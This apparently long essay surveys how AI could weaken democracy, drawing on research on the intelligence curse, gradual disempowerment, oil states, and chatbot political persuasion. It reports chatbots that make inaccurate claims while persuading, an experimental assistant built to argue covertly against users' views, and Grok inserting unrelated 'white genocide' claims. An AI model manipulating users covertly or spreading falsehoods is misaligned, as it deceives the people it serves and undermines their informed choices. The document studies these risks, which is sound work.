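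In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor would gain from a revolution in tense periods, but in quiet periods it would destroy everything worth taking. Each period is tense with probability *q*. If *q* is low, the poor know that any handout will soon stop, so the elite has to offer them the vote. If *q* is above a certain threshold, the elite can keep the peace with repeated handouts and stay in power. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, built a welfare state so early.

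In this model, people have leverage because they can threaten to revolt, and their work and taxes don't matter. The elite shares nothing when there is no threat of revolt, so automated policing that permanently removed the threat would do more damage than an automated economy. The model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, so it cannot be used to predict whether people who already have it would keep it.

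Haggard and Kaufman, in *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012), looked for this kind of conflict in transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000 and found it in only 55% to 58% of cases, even on a generous definition. In the others, foreign powers forced the change, the ruling group split, or rulers gave up power because they expected to design the new institutions to suit themselves. The theory does better in the period it was written to explain. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), used revolutions in neighbouring countries to measure the threat of revolution in Europe from 1820 to 1938. They found strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and some evidence that war also led to wider suffrage.

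Strikes and military service have also helped people win the vote. In April 1893, Belgium's parliament gave all adult men the vote within days of the start of a general strike, though richer and better educated men got extra votes. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men from the age of 19 if they had served in the war. The forum essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that the industrial era was unusual because factories brought workers together in cities, where they could organise, just as governments came to need broad tax bases and mass armies.

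No single kind of leverage explains democracy. Haggard and Kaufman's results are slightly reassuring, because rights that people gained without much pressure from below may not need that pressure to survive. But rulers who shared power because it suited them could later decide to stop sharing it.

### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the idea of economic leverage to AI that can do nearly all human work. The title comes from the "resource curse", the theory that governments with plenty of oil or minerals neglect their people. Drago and Laine's argument has five steps.

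1. Governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI and robots become cheaper and better than people at almost every job.
3. Companies stop hiring, and governments get most of their revenue by taxing the companies that own or use AI.
4. Schools, health care and secure rights no longer increase revenue, so the self-interested reason to provide them disappears.
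5. People without wages have little to bargain with, so they cannot easily make anyone provide these things.

Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army and has to plan for when the oil runs out. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, adds that the main concern is society as a whole having less reason to care about humans, rather than inequality between people.

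A numerical example illustrates the incentive. Suppose a government's revenue is 100. Repression would cut citizens' output, and the taxes they pay, by 20%. The ruler values repression at 5, perhaps because it silences critics.

| Revenue from citizens | Revenue from AI | Revenue lost through repression | Ruler's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 14 | −9 |
| 25 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 2 | +3 |

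The ruler's character is the same in every row. Repression starts to pay when citizens supply less than a quarter of the revenue.

The result depends on the assumptions. If surveillance made repression so precise that it cut output by only 5%, repression would cost the ruler 3.5 of the 70 in revenue that citizens supplied, and it would be profitable even without any automation of the economy. AI might also add revenue without reducing what citizens pay. If total revenue rose to 700 and citizens still paid 70, repression would still cost 14, and a ruler who valued every unit of revenue equally would not repress. But 14 would be only 2% of the budget, so a ruler that rich might not care about losing it.

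The table also leaves out the risk of losing power. Suppose that staying in power is worth 100 to the ruler, and that repression raises the chance of removal by 4 percentage points, which adds an expected loss of 4. Even if citizens supplied only 10, the ruler would then lose 6 in total from repression, more than the ruler would gain. So elections, courts or the threat of revolt could make up for citizens' lost economic leverage, provided AI did not weaken them as well.

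All of this depends on AI far more capable than today's, working with robots. In the essay *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) explores a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very bad outcome. Carvalho thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Gradual disempowerment

In the intelligence curse, rulers and owners neglect people because doing so benefits them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way people could lose influence even if nobody wanted them to.

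Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought. Workers' pay has been about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. If AI replaced people in production, companies would sell less to workers and more to whoever controlled the remaining wealth, which might increasingly be AI systems.

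Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human managers may lose business to one that uses AI to make decisions faster, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival that does not. Every manager and general might prefer to keep people in charge but still automate to avoid falling behind.

Cultural beliefs and customs have needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could create and spread ideas without this limit. People might also get most of their news, advice and friendship from AI, which would change what they wanted and what they were willing to defend.

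Each of these systems would then make it harder to repair the others. Companies that grow rich from automation can spend money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If the state taxes those companies and supports everyone else, people come to depend on the state just as it stops needing their work and taxes. Officials might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until they no longer really made the decisions themselves.

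The two arguments therefore end differently. Under the intelligence curse, a small group still benefits, so giving that group better incentives might solve the problem. In gradual disempowerment, the owners and politicians may eventually lose control too. That would not be power concentration in the ordinary sense, because no small group would have the power. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, a much more speculative claim than that citizens would lose influence over governments.

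Critics doubt that people would let this happen quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that slows the process, even though people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

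Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that wealth from AI would weaken political and cultural resistance. Jedlička is more convincing about the early stages, because workers who can still strike have good reason to act before they lose their jobs. The public could still lose that conflict, especially if people wait until they have less work and fewer taxes to withhold.

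### What happened in oil states

No country has an economy that runs without workers, so researchers look at countries that depend on oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross analysed data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so fewer people demand a say in government. They can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, oil can make a country rich without the education and varied jobs that help people organise.

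Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They thought comparisons like Ross's could mislead, because poorly governed countries often fail to develop other industries and so come to rely on oil. Using data that went back to 1800 in some cases, they examined whether individual countries became less democratic as their reliance on resources grew. They found no such long-run effect, and in some tests resources seemed to help democracy.

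Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the curse began in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. When Andersen and Ross let the effect differ between the two periods, they found in the same data that oil had made it harder for autocracies to become democratic since the 1970s.

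If this is right, who collects the revenue from AI matters a great deal. Oil helped autocrats once the state owned it, but private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government would get the income of an oil state only if it taxed these companies heavily or took them over. Otherwise, much of the power would go to the companies.

Oil money affects countries differently. Drago and Laine cite research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person and long-ruling autocrats. In Oman, 159 of every 1,000 children born died young in 1971, but only 9 did in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the figure was still 109 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion. But Oman is still an absolute monarchy, so its people got hospitals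 and schools but not much political power.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found large oil reserves in 1969. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, gave another possible explanation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, that Norway never depended on oil as heavily as some other oil states. She estimated that oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea.

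These were rough figures given in conversation, and the actual shares vary widely by country and year. Oil supplied about 60% of Saudi Arabia's revenue in 2024 but close to 90% of Kuwait's. Norway's share was well under a tenth in 2020, when prices collapsed, and more than a third in 2022. The ranking is still right, and Norway's budget depends on oil even less than these shares suggest. The government puts its oil income into an investment fund and spends only a small percentage of the fund each year. That spending covers roughly a quarter of the state budget, and taxpayers pay for most of the rest.

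So Norway cannot show whether good institutions would survive if the state hardly needed taxpayers. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* also objected that Norway and Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions caused their different outcomes.

Alaska is a better test of heavy dependence on oil revenue. Oil supplied more than 80% of the state government's general revenue in most years from about 1980 to 2014, and Alaska remained democratic. But it is part of a larger democracy, whose federal courts and constitution protect its voters. Venezuela had no such protection. It had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999, and oil money then helped him weaken the courts and the opposition without losing popular support. An established democracy is safer than a new one, but a few decades of elections do not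 always protect it.

### Pensioners, welfare and the vote

The most natural objection to the intelligence curse is that democracies do not take the vote from people who stop working. Pensioners pay less tax than workers and receive more from the state, yet politicians court them. Since 2011, British governments have generally raised the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, inflation or 2.5%. Pensioners did not need to strike for this, because they vote in large numbers.

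Hadshar accepts that values and ideology affect who has political power, and she does not expect the United States to abolish the vote. But she does not find this very reassuring, because most people in the world do not live in democracies, and beliefs about political rights could change quickly if AI produces much of what people read. She also does not want everyone's rights to depend on powerful people continuing to think that they matter. In a slower scenario, leaders who have never needed ordinary people might stop caring about them, perhaps over a generation.

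Pensioners' votes are valuable even though they don't work, but this does not show that the vote would be secure if nearly everyone were in the same position. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and a government that cancelled elections would face strikes by those workers. If nobody had work to withhold, everyone would have to rely on courts, soldiers and officials to defend elections. Elections could also continue but decide very little, which Hadshar considers more likely in a country like the United States.

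Another objection is that an automated economy would be rich enough to support everyone, and voters would insist on it. Hadshar also expects some redistribution, but she worries that rich countries might look after their own citizens and leave people in poor countries with nothing, given how little they spend on foreign aid now. She also thinks that people living on state payments are less secure than people who can strike.

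Alaska has some experience of this. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016, after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half the payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. Residents had no work to withhold, but they could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who promised full dividends. He has mostly failed to deliver them.

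In less democratic countries, governments can use payments to control people. Venezuela's government has sold subsidised food through committees linked to the ruling party and issued a "homeland card" for access to benefits. In the 2018 presidential election, party workers near polling stations scanned the cards of voters who hoped for a bonus. These voters depended on the government more than it depended on them, which is the reversal Kulveit and colleagues fear.

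Redistribution would probably prevent the worst poverty, and people with food and housing would be better able to organise. But redistribution would protect their political power only if the government could not easily stop paying its critics.

### Jobs and taxes so far

AI may already have reduced hiring for some jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates people's tasks instead of helping people do them.

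Employment has fallen among younger workers in some occupations, but this is still very far from an economy without workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations had stayed stable or grown. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the decline.

Losing a job does not mean losing political power. Unemployed people still vote, and a large group of educated people who cannot find work may threaten a government more than they would if they had jobs. Rising employment and wages would not settle whether people will keep that power, either. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before AI can do everything, so workers might have unusually strong leverage shortly before they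 lose it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5% of revenue across the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In the United States, personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84% of federal revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. Some of that was tax on investments, so the share from work was lower, but the American government still depends on its citizens for most of its money.

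## Elections and public debate

If the state no longer needed people's work and taxes, they would still have their votes. But even a free and honestly counted election restrains a government only if the candidates disagree about decisions that matter, voters have some idea of what the government has been doing, and the winner has enough power to change it.

### Elections that persist without deciding

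Rose Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours how AI might concentrate power in a country like the United States. In her scenario, small groups within the parties choose the candidates and increasingly delegate the work to biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates who get through approve of what the companies are doing. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete by promising voters bigger payments from the state, and voters go along because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few owners decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people read and believe.

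In this scenario, everyone keeps the right to vote and nobody has to break an election law. But control over nominations can severely limit voters' choices, as it does in Iran. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers, approved only seven of the nearly 600 people who registered for the 2021 presidential election. Voters could choose only among candidates who did not threaten clerical rule, and fewer than half of eligible Iranians voted.

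A technology company could not legally exclude anyone, so Hadshar's scenario depends on large assumptions, including AI that can do nearly all human work. If AI stopped improving, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

The parties' AI systems would also have to share a bias, and rejected candidates would have to lack another way into politics. Japan offers some evidence against the second condition. Takahiro Anno, an engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI version of himself that answered voters' questions, and came fifth out of 56. According to *Synthetic political actors*, the party that grew out of his campaign, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in the lower house in 2026. AI may therefore make it easier for outsiders to enter politics, at least while they can get good systems from competing suppliers.

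It is harder to believe that voters would not notice or mind AI concentrating power. Hadshar's interviewer objected that many people already distrust AI companies, and that plenty of rich and powerful people would lose influence too. Hadshar replied that voters might care more about their incomes, or about rights for the AI systems they were dating, than about checks on power. She also thinks journalists and judges may matter more than the public as a whole, and that events could move so fast that they would need AI to decide what deserved their attention. She admits that this is uncertain and that AI might instead leave people better informed.

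Even in her scenario, elected politicians would keep the legal power to tax, regulate or break up the companies. The owners would be safe only if politicians never wanted to use that power or voters never pressed them to. Much therefore depends on how far AI can change what people believe.

### Information dominance

Rozenshtein is more worried about a president's influence over public opinion than a company's. The First Amendment stops the US government from suppressing other people's speech, but under the government speech doctrine it does not restrict what the government itself says. In 2009, for example, the Supreme Court let a Utah city keep a Ten Commandments monument in a park while refusing one from a small religious group, because permanent monuments in a public park are the government's own speech. Rozenshtein points out that the doctrine sets no limit on how much the government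 may say, how often, or how cleverly. In practice, the need for more staff and money to produce more messages has limited the government.

A rough calculation shows how far that limit has fallen. If a government wanted to send each of about 170 million registered voters a different 250-word message every day, it would need about seven million full-time writers, assuming each message took 20 minutes to write. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model used earlier to estimate the cost of surveillance, could write the messages for less than $300,000 a day at its launch price. Delivering them and getting people to read them would be much harder.

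Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal breaking in 2027. A parent in Ohio who worries about safety sees invented local crime statistics and warnings that the congressional investigation threatens police funding. Her neighbour, a law student who cares about civil liberties, reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt that ignores due process. The president's AI system tests and adjusts these messages continuously. The administration also persuades social media companies to show fewer people the hearings, and it posts so much that opponents' messages are hard to find.

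Rozenshtein is probably right that the First Amendment would allow most of the messages, but other law would hinder parts of this plan. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade private companies to punish or suppress speech on the government's behalf, but may not coerce them. Congress also regularly forbids agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda". In 2004 its auditors found that the health department broke this rule by distributing videos that looked like independent news reports. But the auditors could not punish anyone, and the Justice Department told agencies that it read the rule more narrowly.

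China's government was posting propaganda on social media in huge volumes long before it had language models. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that it fabricated about 448 million posts a year, mostly to cheer for the state or change the subject, and that government employees wrote nearly all of them. Documents leaked in August 2025 describe a newer system from the company GoLaxy, which monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies. Rozenshtein says the government has used it to influence elections in Taiwan. In January 2024, Taiwan's voters nevertheless chose the presidential candidate Beijing most opposed.

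### How persuasive chatbots are

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments in which people talk to a chatbot instructed to change their minds. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes one by Hause Lin and colleagues. Two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump.

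Patricia Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of ads tested in the previous two elections. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opposition voters by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. People who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

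In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They had 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants' opinions shifted by an average of 9.4 points. After a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These findings raise a problem for Rozenshtein's example, in which the Ohio neighbours see different messages.

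When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Even so, a campaign that wants to win has little reason to give up the extra persuasion for the sake of accuracy.

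The results are mixed on whether AI persuasion would concentrate power. Bigger models were more persuasive, and a company's own training methods mattered even more, which favours the leading companies. But a model small enough to run on a laptop became as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o when a second model, trained to predict persuasion, picked the best of its draft replies. Small campaigns, foreign governments and cranks could do the same.

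AI can also be more persuasive than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited championship debaters, charity fundraisers, and the best performers in an online persuasion tournament. The table shows how much each group changed people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
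|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13 |

The debaters lost to the AI even though they could prepare for weeks and win up to £1,000. The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more, since its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Listeners were bad at noticing false claims, and whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

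When the same researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline matters less to a campaign that can hold its conversations in the last week before a vote.

Campaigns also need people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, giving their name and email address. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The chatbots that changed the most minds were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised. This suggests that AI could help get supporters to vote, though signing a petition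 takes much less effort than voting.

### Outside the paid experiment

Researchers paid the people in these experiments to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside the experiments, voters can end the chat, and many avoid political discussion altogether. Voters also hear from the other side, whose chatbot may cancel out some of the effect.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose AI assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used the ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation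 at the end.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted roughly 1% and 21% of votes. The 1% shift was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

The gap arose because the arguments often didn't come up and because a passing mention persuaded people less than a proper discussion. Four in ten participants in the stealth group never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers chose a subject with many natural openings and later added features to create more. This explains a factor of about two. Even after adjusting for who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068, so the weakness of passing mentions explains a further factor of about five. People with more openings for the subject in their earlier conversations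 were no more persuaded.

Participants rated the stealth assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed its views harder through a chatbot would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers. Outsiders could also test the chatbot's answers for bias. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed almost immediately.

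This is reassuring about a company that secretly changes a chatbot's instructions before an election, but less so about Hadshar's scenario, which could unfold over many years and through the AI that parties, journalists and officials use. The experiment tested one issue for eight weeks and changed only the instructions, not the model's training. Velez and colleagues also warn that small effects can matter in close elections.

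Some voters start the conversation themselves. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These requests are rare, but people who ask how to vote are inviting the kind of discussion that changed minds in the experiments. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade, but that seems less likely of someone who wants to be told whom to choose.

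### AI that works for voters

The same abilities could help voters hold politicians to account. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens with AI agents that check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Politicians who expected such checks might make fewer dubious claims. Activists in Brazil set a modest precedent in 2016, when they launched a project that uses software called Rosie to look through legislators' expenses and publish suspicious ones.

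Some experiments support Page's hopes. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 2,858 people in Britain. Talking to AI increased their belief in true political information and reduced their belief in false information, about as much as searching the internet did. This suggests that switching from search engines to chatbots need not leave voters worse informed, but it doesn't show that voters would become harder to fool.

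Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which talking to an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Waldron reports that these conversations work even when people think they are talking to a human expert, so the arguments matter more than trust in AI. Other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. The chatbot's instructions largely determine whether it argues for or against them.

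AI may also help groups of citizens reach decisions. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind, small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on divisive issues, and a language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. A government might not act on such a statement, however.

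Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, contrasts this kind of "augmented deliberation" with "automated plebiscites". He imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI system with secretive backers finds public anger about immigration and amplifies it through invented neighbours and soldiers. It then drafts a law for mass deportation and organises the signatures to put it on the ballot. The law passes with 58% of the vote. Every signature and ballot is valid, but the system's backers chose the question and much of the argument.

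Altman's scenario is more convincing than his evidence that it has already begun. He suggests that a fake recording of a liberal politician discussing vote-rigging may have swung Slovakia's 2023 election. The politician's party lost by about five percentage points, which is a large margin for one recording to have caused.

AI that helps everyone take part in public debate can cause problems even when nobody is lying. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that officials who ask for public comments have treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cares. If AI writes the letters, officials can no longer tell whether the senders care, and an agency may be unable to read a million polite and coherent submissions. The agency would probably use AI to summarise them, and the summary would then matter more than the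 letters.

All of these benefits depend on who controls the AI. Page is optimistic only if AI companies have little central influence over what their systems tell people, which he hopes competition and transparency will ensure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that even if every campaign could buy the same model, its maker could decide which positions it will argue for. Civic projects built on a commercial model have the same weakness. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* relies on written instructions to keep an existing model neutral, so a change to the model could alter its answers even if the instructions stayed the same. The company can usually see voters' questions too, and people who fear surveillance may ask fewer.

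### Poland's election in 2023

No government has yet entered a national election with both AI this capable and the will to use it on its own voters. The closest comparison is with elections in which the government dominated older media. Poland's October 2023 election is a useful example because the incumbents had a large advantage and the votes were counted honestly.

When Poland voted in 2023, the Law and Justice party had governed since 2015. It controlled the public broadcaster, TVP, which praised the government and attacked the opposition leader, Donald Tusk, night after night. The state oil company had bought most of the country's regional daily newspapers in 2021. The government also held a referendum on election day, with loaded questions on subjects including migration. Referendum campaigns had no spending limit, so foundations linked to state companies could pay for messages that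 helped the ruling party. International observers concluded that the party's influence over public media and state resources gave it a clear advantage.

Turnout in Poland's 2023 parliamentary election reached 74%, the highest since the end of communism. The governing party, Law and Justice, came first with 35% of the vote but lost power because three opposition groups won 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. Donald Tusk became prime minister that December.

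Poles had other places to get their news. The largest private news channel, TVN, had an American owner, and in 2021 President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, had vetoed a law that would have forced its sale. TVP's bias was also public, so its critics could watch the same bulletin as everyone else, quote it and make fun of it. This would be harder with millions of private conversations, each of them different. Tusk's opposition party also used AI, releasing an advertisement in which a clone of the prime minister's voice read out leaked emails.

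A media advantage may decide a close race even if it cannot save an unpopular government. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, won re-election in July 2020 by 51% to 49%, and observers said that the public broadcaster, TVP, had acted as a campaign tool for him. Nobody can say whether he would have lost without the broadcaster's help, but a shift of little more than 1% of votes would have changed the result.

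Poland also shows how an election can change the government and still decide less than voters expect. Duda remained president until August 2025, and Tusk's coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override his vetoes. Judges chosen by Law and Justice still controlled the Constitutional Tribunal, so Tusk could not undo most of his predecessors' changes to the courts. His government took over TVP by using its rights as the broadcaster's shareholder to dismiss the managers, bypassing the media council that his opponents had set up. Lawyers still disagree about whether this was legal. Even after the takeover, the candidate whom Law and Justice backed narrowly won the presidency in June 2025.

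## AI companies and the governments that depend on them

Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company the way Polish voters removed their government in 2023. Constitutional rights also restrain companies much less than they restrain governments. A government can therefore ask a company to do what the constitution forbids officials to do, and a company can acquire government-like powers without the same limits.

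### Getting a company to do it

After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American phone companies for customers' call records and messages without court orders. AT&T and others cooperated. Qwest refused, and a lawyer for its former chief executive later said it did so because the agency had no warrant and did not want to seek one. Customers sued the companies that had helped, but in 2008 Congress granted the companies retroactive immunity in the same law that created Section 702. Suing the government was also hard because the programme was secret.

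American courts enforce constitutional rights against private parties only if they find "state action". The Supreme Court established this in the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), when it struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination by hotels, theatres and railways because the Fourteenth Amendment restrains only states. The Court made one of its few exceptions in *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), when it held that a Jehovah's Witness had a right to hand out leaflets on the pavements of a town owned by a shipbuilding company. It has since confined that exception to functions that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running elections, so supplying an AI model is very unlikely to qualify.

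The exceptions that matter most here apply when officials coerce a company, strongly encourage it or use it as their agent. In *Norwood v. Harrison* (1973), the Supreme Court called it axiomatic that a state may not induce private persons to do what the Constitution forbids the state to do. That seems to rule out the workaround, but inducement is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the plaintiffs argued that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts. They lost because they could not trace particular removals to that pressure. The companies had their own reasons for removing posts, which made the link harder to show.

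A company that acts on its own initiative is even more useful to the government. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court ruled that federal agents could look at it again without a warrant because the first search was private. The same rule would probably apply to an AI company that scans its users' conversations for safety reasons and reports some of them to the police. But most scanning is now done by software alone, and American appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that only a company's software has examined.

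### Europe's duty to protect

European human rights law goes further than the US constitution in requiring states to protect people from each other. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin had repeated evidence that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but they left the boy with him, and a later beating caused permanent brain damage. The US Supreme Court held that the constitution gave the boy no right to the state's protection from his father. In *Z and Others v. United Kingdom* (2001), an English council had known for more than four years that four children were suffering severe neglect at home. The European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated their rights by failing to protect them.

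The same duty covers harm by companies. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private employer read an engineer's messages, including some to his fiancée, and dismissed him for using a work account for personal purposes. No official had read them, but Romania still violated his right to privacy because its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the monitoring or had a good enough reason for it.

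| Situation | US constitution | European Convention on Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Officials make a company carry out a search | Rights apply if the company acted as the government's agent | Rights apply |
| A company searches for its own reasons | Usually no constitutional claim | The state must give people reasonable protection |
| The company passes the results to the police | Police may usually look at what the company saw | Police need a clear legal basis and must act proportionately |

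In the middle case, Congress and the states can protect Americans by passing privacy laws that bind companies, but they may choose not to.

Europe's duty has limits too. It binds the state, so someone with a complaint about a company has to show that national law or the national courts failed. That takes years, and governments have a good deal of discretion over how to protect people. The EU's AI Act binds companies directly but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. More broadly, an AI company could respect every user's privacy and still become indispensable to the state. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that rights law deals with separate injuries to individuals and leaves little room to challenge a gradual accumulation of power.

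China mostly avoids the problem by giving companies no right to refuse. Its 2017 intelligence law requires all organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In the United States, a supplier can refuse the government, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

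American law does not clearly forbid autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department's directive allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human judgement, and agencies already buy Americans' location records without a warrant. So when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts permit "any lawful use", he was asking for much of what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

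Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth then met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Officials also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to supply what they wanted. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

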